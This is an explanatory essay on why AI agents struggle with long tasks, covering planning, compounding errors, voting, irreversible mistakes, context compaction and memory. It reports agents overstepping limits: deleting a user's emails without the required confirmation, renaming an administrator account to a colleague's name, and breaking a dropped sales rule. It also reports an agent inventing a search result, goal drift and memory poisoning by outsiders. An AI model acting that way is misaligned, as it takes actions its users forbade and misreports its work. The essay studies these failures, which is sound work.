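A language model writes one token at a time. Critics have argued that it therefore doesn't search at all and only picks whatever looks plausible next. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* tested this idea on questions that an agent answers by following links in a database. To find where the director of *Jaws* went to university, for example, the agent would start at the film, follow the link "director", and then follow "education". Every question had a path to its answer, so any failure had to come from the agent's choices.

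They compared several ways of choosing a link. The simplest took the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept the eight best partial paths, but still ranked them by adding up the scores of the steps taken so far. Lookahead simulated two steps before choosing. The researchers also identified traps, which are links that score well but lead away from the answer. "Filming location" might be one in the *Jaws* example, since the question asks "where". The averages over three sets of questions were:

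| | Best next step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps more often than the simplest method did, which shows that considering more paths doesn't help if the agent ranks them by how good they look so far. The first step largely decided the outcome. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct link, and all failed when forced to start with a trap.

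FLARE, the researchers' own method, applies Monte Carlo tree search to language-model agents. At each decision, the language model generates up to eight possible actions. FLARE runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep, and the model scores the trajectories by comparing them with one another. Each score counts towards the action that began the trajectory. FLARE then takes the best action and plans again from the new situation. On average, accuracy was 11 to 12 points higher with FLARE than with taking the best next step. In five out of six comparisons, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) did better with FLARE than the much larger GPT-4o did without it.

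The researchers also proved that choosing the best-scoring step can lead to arbitrarily bad results, and that no fixed beam width prevents this. A beam that keeps eight paths fails if nine bad first steps score better than the good one. Looking one step further ahead solves the tasks constructed for the proof. But the proof allows for scores that contain no information about the future. If the score were an accurate value function, always taking the best-scoring step would produce the best possible plan. So the proof doesn't settle whether language models can plan, which depends on how much their preference for one step over another already reflects what comes later.

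The diagnosis also may not hold for current reasoning models. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and most of the questions needed only one to four steps. The agent used to represent "reasoning" had to take whichever step scored best. A current reasoning model can write thousands of words before it acts, so it can test a plan in that text and go back if the plan fails.

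One of the paper's own results suggests the same. On simulated household chores, an agent that reasoned step by step succeeded 61.3% of the time, and FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model that had learned through RL to think before acting reached 77.4% without an external search, a difference from FLARE of less than one chore in a test of 200. Tree search that committed to a whole plan reached 73.5%, so FLARE's replanning after each action probably helped as well.

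### The claim that language models can't plan

Before reasoning models appeared, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued in 2023 and 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but can help by suggesting plans for other software to check. Much of their evidence came from PlanBench, their test of formal planning problems. Language models couldn't reliably solve its block puzzles, which had at most 5 blocks and needed at most 16 steps. The models failed almost completely when the researchers renamed the blocks and actions to disguise the puzzles, which suggested that earlier successes had come from familiar wording.

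Newer models do far better on much harder problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks of eight types from an international planning competition. Some had as many as 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Corrêa and colleagues compared them with classical planners, which are programs built specifically to search for such plans. The study, updated in 2026, also repeated every task with random strings in place of meaningful names:

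| System | Tasks solved (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, when the tasks used normal names, and almost matched it when they used random ones. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight types of task despite the random names, so it may have remembered solutions to similar problems. But it never recognised the other four types, and it failed only 7 of the 141 tasks of those types that it had solved with normal names, so recognition can't explain most of the result.

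The results still vary with the kind of planning. The language models did best on tasks with repetitive patterns, such as making sandwiches for children with allergies. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator carrying passengers. An elevator can deliver passengers one at a time without undoing earlier deliveries, so even a very long plan may need little search. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one badly placed box can permanently block the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. When rearranging blocks, Gemini often put them all on the table and rebuilt from there, which takes extra moves but keeps the subgoals from interfering with each other.

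The classical planners also needed much less computing power. They typically solved a task within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. The study accepted any valid plan, but finding the shortest one is harder, and classical planners still have a clear lead there. Even so, the old claim no longer holds for problems with exact, known rules. In the company, however, the agent doesn't have a complete list of what each action will do.

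### Plans inside neural networks

Reasoning models do much of their planning in the text they write before answering. Researchers have also looked for plans inside networks that produce no such text. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent that had learned purely by trial and error, without a built-in world model or search procedure. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to extract one piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes could predict whether the agent would later push a box from it, and in which direction.

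Together these predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to their targets, often covering the rest of the puzzle. The agent extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Searching from both ends saves a lot of work. With ten options at each step, two ten-step searches cover 2 × 10¹⁰ sequences, while one twenty-step search covers 10²⁰. The agent also dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues altered the internal plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match, so the plan was a cause of its actions.

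Chess networks look a shorter distance ahead. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, and its network plays well even without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave the network difficult puzzles and examined what it computed before choosing a move. A probe could read the network's own next move after the opponent's reply, the third move counting both players' turns, with 92% accuracy. Altering the information stored on that third move's destination square could cut the probability of the correct first move from, for example, 50% to 13%. The network had solved these puzzles and a weaker version hadn't, so the figures don't describe its play in general.

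*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network contained traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the signal was weak by then. The network also considered more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the information about one line, the network often switched to another.

A network can find a good plan and still not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared in the middle layers of Leela's network but the final output was a different move. The lookahead was working normally. Most of these puzzles required giving up a piece, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. Sandmann and colleagues recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles by pushing the network's activity away from safe play. Testing only a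 system's choices can therefore underestimate how well it plans.

The best-known example of a language model planning ahead is a rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began the second line, the model already represented "rabbit", the seventh word of that line. When the researchers replaced that representation with another, the model changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

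Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and also shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. In their simplest case, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest Qwen-3 model they examined, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest always wrote "a". But this takes only one word of foresight. When Hanna and Ameisen made the models aim for a different rhyme in a couplet, the larger ones often changed the last word without preparing for it earlier in the line.

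Other studies of rhyming differ on how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports it in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because inserting a new rhyme into the network changed both the last word and the words before it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could also read the coming rhyme from models in three families at the end of the first line. But only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information stored there, while the others kept drawing on the word they had to rhyme with. The findings are compatible, since a network may be able to use a plan that researchers insert without normally making one itself.

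Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why these plans are so short. While a language model learns to imitate text, it is always given the correct previous words. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", it still predicts the next word from the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't make the rest harder. In RL, the model has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes, so planning may help it more. None of these rhyming studies covers the large reasoning models that have had the most RL training.

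## Carrying out long plans without accumulating errors

Suppose the agent running the kitchen equipment company has found a good plan. It still has to carry the plan out through roughly 150,000 actions. In the harshest case, a single wrong action ruins everything. If each action succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, then two in a row succeed with probability p × p, and n in a row with probability

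success = pⁿ

To find how long a task the agent can complete with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has even odds of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9% right has even odds of completing 693.

| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 90% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
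| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

To have an even chance of completing 150,000 actions, the agent could make only about one error per 216,000 actions. People don't work that accurately either, yet companies survive for decades, so most errors in a company can't be fatal.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success, from 34 steps to 69, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on tests made of short questions while the length of task agents can complete is growing quickly.

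### Half-lives

METR rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human work. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of a task, however far it has already got. This chance of failing next, having not failed so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays. With T for the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time,

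success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its half-life. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He judged that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable number, but he didn't test this formally. The model fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at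 correcting their earlier mistakes, though pooling people of different ability could also produce the pattern.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, which can be written as

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

Here k = 1 gives a constant hazard, and a smaller k means the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a half-life of 10 hours, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises predicted success on a 20-hour task from 25% to 35%. But it also reduces the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time from about nine minutes to about half a minute. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than this one and typically puts the 99% length about 20 times higher. The data therefore provide very little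 evidence about how long an agent can work at the reliability a business needs.

The hazard may also only appear to fall. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and the other half carry 10%. The agent would complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, those figures would be 70%, 49% and 34%. The hazard therefore appears to fall across the whole set, although it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that neither METR's type of curve nor Ord's newer one can rule it out, however precise the data.

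Zhao looked instead at repeated attempts at the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at one-hour tasks is exactly as hard as succeeding once at two-hour tasks with the same mix of difficulty. Two fresh starts are harder than one longer run if the hazard falls, and easier if it rises. No model in METR's data showed clear signs of a falling hazard. Five leading models in METR's earlier data release showed signs of a rising one. The evidence in the later release was mixed, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. Even a rising hazard could just mean that longer tasks are harder for agents than the human time suggests. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

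### The argument that errors must compound

In 2023 Yann LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue that language models, which write one token at a time, are a dead end. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) explains that if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely correct only 37% of the time, and much longer answers almost never are. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that this argument is about carrying out a plan and doesn't show that a model can't find a good one.

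The argument assumes that the model never corrects itself. In practice, language models often revise something they wrote earlier in the same answer. Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them before they do harm. Only 0.1% of its steps then cause lasting damage, so the 99% agent performs like a 99.9% agent and has even odds over 693 steps instead of 69. If it repaired 99 in 100, it would have even odds over 6,931. In general, if e is the error rate and r is the share of errors repaired, the rate that matters is

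e(1 − r)

An agent can therefore manage longer tasks by getting better at repairing its errors, even if it makes just as many. But repairs take extra steps, which can go wrong too.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* also argues that some tokens are more prone to error than others. A few key tokens determine the direction of an answer, while most of the others are easy to get right. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest are almost always right, the answer is correct about 82% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, the answer would almost never be correct.

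### When one error leads to another

The pⁿ model also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands one job in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but does all its other jobs perfectly. It gets 99% of its steps right on average, and it still completes 99% of its jobs, however long they are.

Dependence can also make things worse, because an agent may build on its own mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which each earlier error adds a fixed amount c to the chance of failure at every later step. If the first step fails with probability q, then step t fails with probability of about

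q(1 + c)^(t−1)

With q = 0.1% and c = 5 percentage points, for example, the chance of failure reaches 12.5% by step 100. The paper doesn't fit this model to data, so the example only shows how quickly failure could become more likely.

Researchers met a similar problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving rarely show how to get back from the edge. Suppose the agent errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations like the expert's. After its first error it is somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of T steps, an error at the first step then costs T steps, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives

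expected wrong steps ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.1%, an agent takes about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps, but about 20 in a task of 200. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total loss from errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Practice at recovering from errors can keep the total from growing with the square of the task's length. If the agent can get back on course within u steps, each error leads to at most u wrong steps, so the total is at most εTu. With u = 5, the 200-step task would have about one wrong step instead of 20. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a way to provide this practice. The agent acts, the expert says what the agent should have done in each situation it reached, and the agent trains on those answers. The training data then include situations the agent reached through its own mistakes.

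RL provides similar practice without an expert, because the agent has to continue from its own mistakes to earn any reward. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers proposed using RL to train language models for this reason as early as 2015.

### Following a plan supplied in advance

Sinha and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment needed to answer Zhao's question, lengthening a single task one step at a time. The model gets a dictionary in which each word stands for a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and all the necessary knowledge (the dictionary), it only has to carry out the steps.

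All but the smallest open models in the main experiment got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers judged each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, so the decline didn't come from counting one early mistake repeatedly.

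The two possible causes were that the model's input was getting longer and that it contained more and more of the model's own errors. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no less affected.

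Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) similarly suggests that a model may detect an error in its own output and then carry on as if the task required errors.

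Reasoning before each answer solved the problem on this task. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Their written reasoning also didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting old turns helped models that didn't reason first, but an agent can only do this when it no longer needs the information in those turns. Telling models to recheck their work was less reliable because it used up the context window and some models made new mistakes while checking.

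Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single answer. Without it, none of the large models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, and with a required success rate of 80%, the limits were:

| Model | Additions in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If every step were equally reliable, the results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, both 2025 models, would mean accuracies of about 99.99% and about 99.95% per step. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish them.

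Keeping a running total is much simpler than real work, where it is often unclear which steps were mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent tests. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved something like self-conditioning, such as repeating an action that had already failed.

### A million steps without an error

A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes about a million moves. When researchers asked leading reasoning models for a complete solution, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, and failed with more.

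*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that completed the 20-disk puzzle perfectly by using separate model calls for every move. Each call received only the current position, the previous move and a strategy supplied by the developers, and returned the next move and the resulting position. No call received a history of earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning couldn't build up.

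For each move, MAKER kept asking the model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single answer is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with one another. The correct answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million. The system would then complete all million moves about a third of the time. A lead of four raises this to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical for very long tasks. The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a thinking mode. Its error rate was around one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough.

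Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. MAKER therefore discarded unusually long or badly formatted answers, which were more often wrong and sometimes repeated the same mistake. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting compares the model's answers only with each other. It can replace an outside check only if each step has one right answer, the model gives that answer more often than any other, and a program can tell when two answers match. The steps also have to be small. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and the number of calls needed would rise exponentially with the length of the series.

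The kitchen equipment company could use voting to copy the amount from an invoice. It couldn't use this kind of voting to write to an angry supplier, because ten good letters would all be different. It could use voting to decide whether to offer a refund, but if the model misunderstands the contract, most of the votes may be wrong in the same way. Comparing the accounts with the bank statement is a stronger check, since it can catch a wrong payment even when the votes were unanimous.

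### What goes wrong in long runs

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that are harder to divide up. They took short tasks that agents could do and lengthened them by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 to use websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms.

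Success usually held up for a while and then dropped sharply. The GPT-5 models' success with the robot arms fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. Even if the first extension had tripled the amount of work, independent errors would have lowered success only to about 79%. Errors were especially damaging in the robot tasks because the model had to write the whole plan before the arms moved, so it couldn't correct them along the way.

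A language model sorted the failures into seven types, and its labels agreed well with a person's on 40 sample runs. Wang and colleagues report that planning errors and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. The most common planning error was dividing the task badly. The memory failures included losing information and ignoring an earlier instruction. Their chart groups failures by kind of task rather than by length, so it is better evidence that these failures are common than that they become more common as tasks get longer.

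These results complement those of Sinha and colleagues, who removed planning from the task. When agents have to make the plan too, one bad decision can do more damage than many small slips. In one example, an agent forgets to exclude deleted records from a database table, then uses that table for all its later analysis. Even if every later step is correct in itself, all the results are wrong.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents in full and identify the earliest error that led to each failure. In the larger of their two collections of runs, this error typically appeared 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, the most common cause was a wrong decision despite adequate information, at 42%. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never done.

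In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they soon got stuck again.

This suggests that many errors are repairable in principle, but a collection of failed runs leaves out every run that an agent rescued, so it can't be used to estimate r, the share of errors repaired. Most of the runs were also fairly short, and no human annotators checked the language model's labels. According to those labels, an independent reviewer looking at the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but nobody reran the tasks with such a reviewer.

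### Errors that can't be undone

Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would have let it try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

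An error is repairable if the agent can notice it and restore what it changed before the damage spreads. An agent can correct a wrong figure in a draft budget, but it can't recover the only copy of the customer records after deleting it, or take back a confidential price list it sent to a competitor. Whether an error is repairable can also depend on timing, since a mistaken order may be easy to cancel until the supplier ships it.

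Let i be the share of errors that can't be undone, and let r now be the share of the other errors that the agent repairs. The rate of lasting errors is then

e(i + (1 − i)(1 − r))

Suppose the agent errs at 1% of its steps and one error in twenty is irreversible. If it repairs nine in ten of the others, it has even odds of completing about 480 steps without an unrepaired error, compared with 693 if every error were repairable at the same rate. Even if it repaired all the reversible errors, it would reach only about 1,390 steps at even odds. To go further, it would have to make fewer irreversible errors.

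Going back to a saved state and trying again would have fixed only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. Retrying can also cause new damage. If the company's agent pays a supplier and then returns to a state saved before the payment, it may pay again. Ordinary software prevents this by labelling each request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. But an agent writes its request from scratch each time, so the second payment may look like a new one.

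The company can reduce the risk by adding safeguards before irreversible actions. The agent can change a product description without asking anyone, because the change is easy to undo. Before it signs a five-year lease or deletes records, it could make a backup, have a separate system review the evidence, or wait for a person's approval. Irreversible actions are a small share of the 150,000, so checking them carefully would add little work. But the agent has to recognise them in advance, and renaming an account may also have looked harmless.

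## Keeping track of goals and lessons over a long task

A rule such as "ask us before signing a lease" protects the kitchen equipment company only if the agent still remembers it when a lease comes up, perhaps 20 months after the owners gave it. The agent has to remember the goal and its limits, the state of the work, the reasons for past decisions and the lessons it has learned. If it forgets those reasons and lessons, it may undo a good decision or keep hiring the courier who breaks the glass jugs.

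The state of the work is the easiest to recover, because the bank statement and stock system record most of it. A rule the owners mentioned once in a chat may not be recorded anywhere else.

### The context window

A language model can use what it learned in training and the text in its context window without looking anything up. In an agent, that text starts with the instructions and grows with every action and result. If the agent takes 200 actions a day and each adds 1,000 tokens, a million-token window fills up in five working days.

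Accuracy tends to fall well before then, even when all the relevant information is still in the window. Researchers call this context rot. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Some lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million, while GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points to 5.8. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Reasoning models did better at every length.

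How much a model's performance drops as its input grows depends on the task. Finding one fact is fairly easy. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on keeping track of a changing state and on learning a pattern from observations. Performance on both tasks got significantly worse with longer inputs, even in models that scored similarly on recall tests. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on several basic tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens or more, but their performance collapsed on harder versions. The company's agent might therefore find the price it agreed with a supplier in March but lose count of the stock after forty deliveries and returns.

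A model's accuracy also depends on where the evidence is in its input. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle, even though the inputs had at most 16,000 tokens.

### Summaries

When the context window is nearly full, most harnesses ask the model to summarise the work so far, then replace the old text with the summary. This is called compaction. *RECAP* (2026) has the model summarise its progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any data needed to continue. The new context then contains the original task, the summary and the agent's latest action with its result. Many harnesses keep less and rely on the summary to restate the task.

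*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes two built-in weaknesses of summaries. The model writes a summary before knowing what the agent will later need. Each summary also builds on the previous one, so once information is omitted, it is lost unless the agent finds it somewhere else. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect an omission by reading the summary alone.

On tests of long tasks, compaction does little harm. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, made agents summarise after anywhere from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing research papers when it had to summarise more often. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frequent compaction reduces accuracy little or not at all, and that long contexts can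 cost up to seven times as much to run. *EdgeBench* (2026), however, found that a larger window helped. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours.

Salle and colleagues think the losses are small because these tests give the agent a fixed goal and a disk full of its own files, which it can reread. Rules are a different matter. In one of their tests, the agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. The instruction for writing summaries explicitly asked for constraints, but the rules disappeared anyway:

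| Summary | Rules missing, out of three |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. These differences between models may explain part of the rise in the table, since models that summarise more often account for a larger share of the later rows. Some agents broke the rules, but they started doing so before the first summary, so forgetting can't explain why they started.

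Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue, though incorrectly, without a prohibition.

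### How the company loses a supplier

In the second month, the owners tell the agent in a chat not to sell mixers on online marketplaces, because the manufacturer's terms forbid it. That week's summary reads "Sales channels: own website and hotels. No marketplaces (manufacturer's terms)." A month later the agent is busy with a late shipment, and the line has shrunk to "Sales channels: own website and hotels." The shorter line is still true, and nothing in it shows that a rule is missing.

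In the ninth month, sales are behind target. The agent notices that the company has never tried marketplaces, predicts that selling on them would raise sales by 15%, and lists the mixers there. The manufacturer then ends the contract. The prediction about demand may have been accurate, and the agent acted reasonably at every step after the half-sentence was lost.

With one summary a week, the rule had to survive about 30 summaries. If each summary has an independent 95% chance of keeping the rule, its chance of surviving all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If each has a 99% chance, the rule's chance of surviving rises to 74%. Each summary would need a 99.93% chance of keeping the rule for it to have a 90% chance of surviving all 150 or so summaries in three years.

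A similar failure happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting Yue's emails without doing so. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then tested an agent that was told to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until instructed. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed an instruction that was in its context.

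Across their wider tests, which mostly used small open models, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints. The researchers then had a second small model read each user message and add any constraint to a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. This kept over 90% of the constraints. The list would have saved the mixer contract, because the owners stated the rule in a chat. It would have missed a rule that appeared only in the manufacturer's contract, because the second model read only user messages.

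### Notes and databases

An agent can also write information to files or a database outside its context. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent retrieves relevant notes into its context, updates them after it acts, and maintains the collection over time. Storage space is practically unlimited, so the difficulty is retrieving the right note at the right moment.

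One influential design, described in a survey by Chen and colleagues, scores each note on how recent, important and relevant it is, then adds the scores. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the agent searches for "ways to raise sales". Yesterday's note on a discount might get 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.1. The seven-month-old marketplace rule might get only 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the search may never return it. Salle and colleagues found that storing information isn't enough. They saved the entire history to a file before each summary and told the agent where it was, but this didn't improve the agent's scores.

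Notes also go out of date. If the supplier changes its payment terms twice, the database may contain three versions of them. Chen and colleagues cite a test of this kind of interference between old and new information, in which seven systems averaged 27.9% accuracy. Questions that combined several facts were among the hardest. They also cite evidence that irrelevant sessions make recall less reliable long before the store is full. A model may also give a note too much weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note that was irrelevant to the task, while Claude ignored it. Because the agent relies on its notes, an outsider who gets a false one into the store can influence what the agent does months later.

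Memory tests are only beginning to cover the length of a job. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests whether memory makes an agent an experienced user of particular software, using histories of more than 100 million tokens. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks how an agent's behaviour changes over many sessions as its memory accumulates, whereas most earlier tests measured behaviour only once.

### Drifting away from the goal

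An agent can also stop following a goal that is still in its context. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured this over more than 100,000 tokens. Each agent received a goal, then either encountered competing goals or had to pursue another goal as a means to the first. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required adapting over a long period and something pushed them away from the goal. The drift seemed to come partly from agents becoming more likely to repeat patterns as the context grew. The company's agent might spend six months saving cash to invest, then keep saving because its record consists mostly of saving.

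*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models resist goal drift better. Recent agents running a simulated hedge fund mostly kept to maximising profit under pressure. But when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued in the same direction. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further ones more likely. The company's owners therefore couldn't necessarily correct a drifting agent by installing a better model and giving it the old logs.

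Training can help with both forgetting and drift. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. The company suspended access to it after it took unwanted actions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures and made other changes at the same time, so the size of the effect is unknown. The finding suggests that some behaviour that seems to come from a bad goal is partly caused by forgotten instructions.

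### Learning on the job

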